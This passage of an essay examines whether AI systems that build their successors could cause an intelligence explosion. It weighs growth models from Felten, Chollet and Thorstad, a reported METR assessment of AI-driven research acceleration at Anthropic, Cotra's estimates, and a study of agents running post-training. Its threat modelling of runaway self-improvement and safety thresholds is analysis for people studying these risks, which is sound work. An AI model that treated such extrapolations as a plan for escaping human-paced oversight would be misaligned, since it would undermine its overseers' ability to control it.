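The sceptics' best argument is that the exponents are too small. Ed Felten argued this from computer chess in a January 2018 post for CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University. Over more than 30 years, computing power and the performance of chess algorithms both grew exponentially, while the programs' ratings rose almost linearly. If designing machines is like chess, Felten argued, exponentially better designers will make only steady progress. He calculated that if a machine's rate of improvement were proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence would grow barely faster than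 linearly.

In the model above, we can represent this with dK/dt = 1 + ln K. At time 10, K is about 35, close to the 36 in the first row. But at time 100, K is only about 620, compared with 2,601 in that row. Felten's machine redesigns itself throughout, yet the returns are too small for an explosion.

The chess record is weaker evidence than it looks. Every 100 rating points multiply a player's odds of winning by about 1.8, so a steady rise in ratings means exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Better programs can also raise ratings without more computing power. Yudkowsky notes that Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, performed 11.8 billion operations a second and had a rating of about 2,700. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with only 2.4 billion, about a fifth of the computing power, although human programmers made the changes.

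Chollet had proposed a more pessimistic model in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). He simulated a scientific field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random cost. Researchers arrived one at a time, and each spent the same budget on the best remaining discoveries. The first achieved an average impact of 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concluded that the value of discoveries falls exponentially. He then imagined an AI that rewrites its own code after each discovery. If its discoveries are worth 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, their total never reaches 2. The AI's speed is therefore limited while each discovery is worth less than the last, so its progress slows toward zero.

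Chollet's figures are much closer to a square-root law than to an exponential fall. In an exponential fall, each researcher would achieve less than the one before by the same percentage, but the second achieved 61% less than the first and the third only 21% less than the second. Total impact after each researcher was 801, 1,111 and 1,357. If it had grown with the square root of total effort, it would have been 801, 1,133 and 1,387. Chollet's assumptions lead to roughly this law until the researchers have done about a third of all the work in the field.

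A square-root law corresponds to an a of −1, which slows growth considerably. Even so, an AI whose speed rose in proportion to its knowledge would make steady progress. If its speed rose faster than the square of its knowledge, progress would explode, at least until the field began to run out of discoveries. Chollet offered the model without data and told readers to treat it as "something you've read on a random blog".

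Thorstad relies on records of real research. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the progress researchers made for a given amount of effort in sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years, fell 18-fold. Thorstad thinks good ideas become harder to find because of the problems, not the researchers, so the same would happen if machines did the research. He also argues that one slow component can hold back everything else. If engineers can't speed up a step that takes a tenth of an algorithm's running time, they can make the whole algorithm at most ten times faster.

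An intelligence explosion also requires fast growth to continue, which it often doesn't. Thorstad cites a 1960 model that fitted world population growth well and implied that the population would become infinite by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Moore's law shows that poor returns can coexist with exponential growth for a long time. Chips kept improving because companies kept putting more money and labour into research. Thorstad calls that unsustainable, and with human researchers it surely is, because their number cannot keep doubling for long. A system whose products can do research might supply the extra labour itself. Falling returns lower a, but whether a + b is above 1 also depends on how much a better product speeds up the research that leads to the next one. The records from medicine and chips are not enough to determine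 this, because new drugs do not do research and people have so far done most of the research behind new chips.

### Models that build their successors

The machine in Good's argument designs other machines and never has to alter itself. An AI company could work the same way, with each model writing the training code and much of the data for the next. No model would change its own weights or update rule, so none would modify itself. But if we treat the whole company, including its staff, models and computers, as one system, that system would change its own learning mechanism with every generation.

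Suppose the first model takes ten months to build, and each new model shortens the next round by 20%. The rounds last 10, 8, 6.4 months and so on, and any number of them add up to less than 50 months. If four months of every round are human work that never gets faster, only the other six months shrink by 20% each time. The rounds then last 10, 8.8, 7.84 months and so on, and can never get shorter than four. Only the first case produces an explosion, although the models have the same power to change themselves in both.

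*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is the most detailed outside study so far of AI R&D acceleration at a real company. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for more than eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

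The published estimate is based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure falls to 1.4 if METR includes models from all developers. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If so, Anthropic would be progressing at roughly 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help, instead of twice.

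Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR saw no clear obstacle that would keep progress from speeding up again in the coming year. The finding is important because bottlenecks separate the two cases above, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

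An intelligence explosion would require faster progress to produce AI models that speed up research again, and by enough each time. A single doubling of the rate of progress is not sufficient. In the model, doubling I raised K at time 10 from 36 to 121, but K still grew along the same kind of curve as before.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that this could happen very quickly. Cotra first estimates how much faster researchers must be working. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power for training. If each used to contribute half, and computing power still grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double total progress. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if that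 matters as much as their labour, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that researchers must be working roughly ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally report a labour speed-up of about twelve times.

If better models keep raising that figure, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the same calculation is evidence of steep diminishing returns, since a tenfold speed-up in labour only doubles progress. Cotra notes that the speed-up from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, because the human workforce grows no faster than before. Progress will accelerate further only if the models' contribution grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems, and one year of data from one company is too little to estimate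 that well.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". It applies when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, or when the company expects it to be. Cotra thought the company had already crossed this threshold. She reports that Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in a securities filing earlier that week. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. None of these judgements depends on whether any model can edit itself.

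### Agents that train other models

Human researchers still do an essential part of the work. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". A 2026 study from Tsinghua University and other institutions, *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, gives some idea of where agents fall short. It examined agents in charge of post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text.

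According to the newsletter Turing Post, the agents made 1,338 attempts, which included 5,111 training runs, and raised the models' average benchmark score from 10.4% to 23.0%. The researchers distinguished between carrying out a training plan (such as by preparing data, fixing bugs and tuning settings) and changing it (such as by switching to another training method). The agents were good at carrying out a plan, but they usually kept to the one they chose at the start and tried a different one in only about 2% of cases. The choice often depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code mostly retrained all of a model's weights, while Codex CLI preferred methods that train only a few.

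The average attempt contained fewer than four training runs, so the agents had few chances to change course. But help from the researchers also had little effect on their habit of making small adjustments instead of changing plans. With memory, skills and feedback, the agents' average score on a programming test rose from 41.4% to 62.8%, but they were no more likely to change their plans. With human advice, they chose a better plan at first, then went back to small adjustments. Two to eight times as much computing power helped on easier tasks but made almost no difference on the hardest.

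These agents had a great deal of control over another model's learning mechanism but used little of that control. The experiment also did not complete a loop, because the models they trained did not go on to train others. The results are still compatible with METR's. In a company, people can choose the strategy while agents do the rest of the work much faster than people could. This can speed up research considerably, but the time people take to choose the strategy, like the four months of human work, then limits how short a round can get.

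### False reassurance and false alarm

Calling every learner self-modifying can make a new kind of system look familiar. Suppose a company has run 1,000 programs that learn from their own results using fixed update rules, and has never seen runaway growth. It now plans to let a group of models rewrite the code that trains their successors. If its staff describe all these systems as self-modifying, they will wrongly treat the earlier programs as reassuring precedents, even though nothing those programs learned ever improved the code that trained them.

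People make the same mistake with human history when they argue that self-improving machines are nothing to worry about because humans have always improved themselves and no explosion followed. Humans have always improved themselves in the sense of learning, teaching and making tools, but they did so with brains that worked at the same speed throughout. Self-improving machines might replace the slowest part of the process. A defender could still argue from history that other bottlenecks would take over, as Chollet and Thorstad do, but would then need evidence about those bottlenecks.

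Calling all learning self-modification can also cause needless alarm, by making a spam filter that retrains every night on users' reports look like the start of an intelligence explosion. A better filter does not help anyone design a better training procedure. It also lets less spam through, so users send fewer reports and the filter has less to learn from the next night. Its improvement therefore slows down as it gets better, while an explosion requires improvement to speed up.

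A law against self-modifying AI, in the broad sense of the term, would ban adaptive spam filters and chess programs that train on their own games. Regulators who wanted to exempt them would have to check whether each system's improvements speed up its later improvements. They would have to do the same for an AI company as a whole, even if its models never change their own weights.
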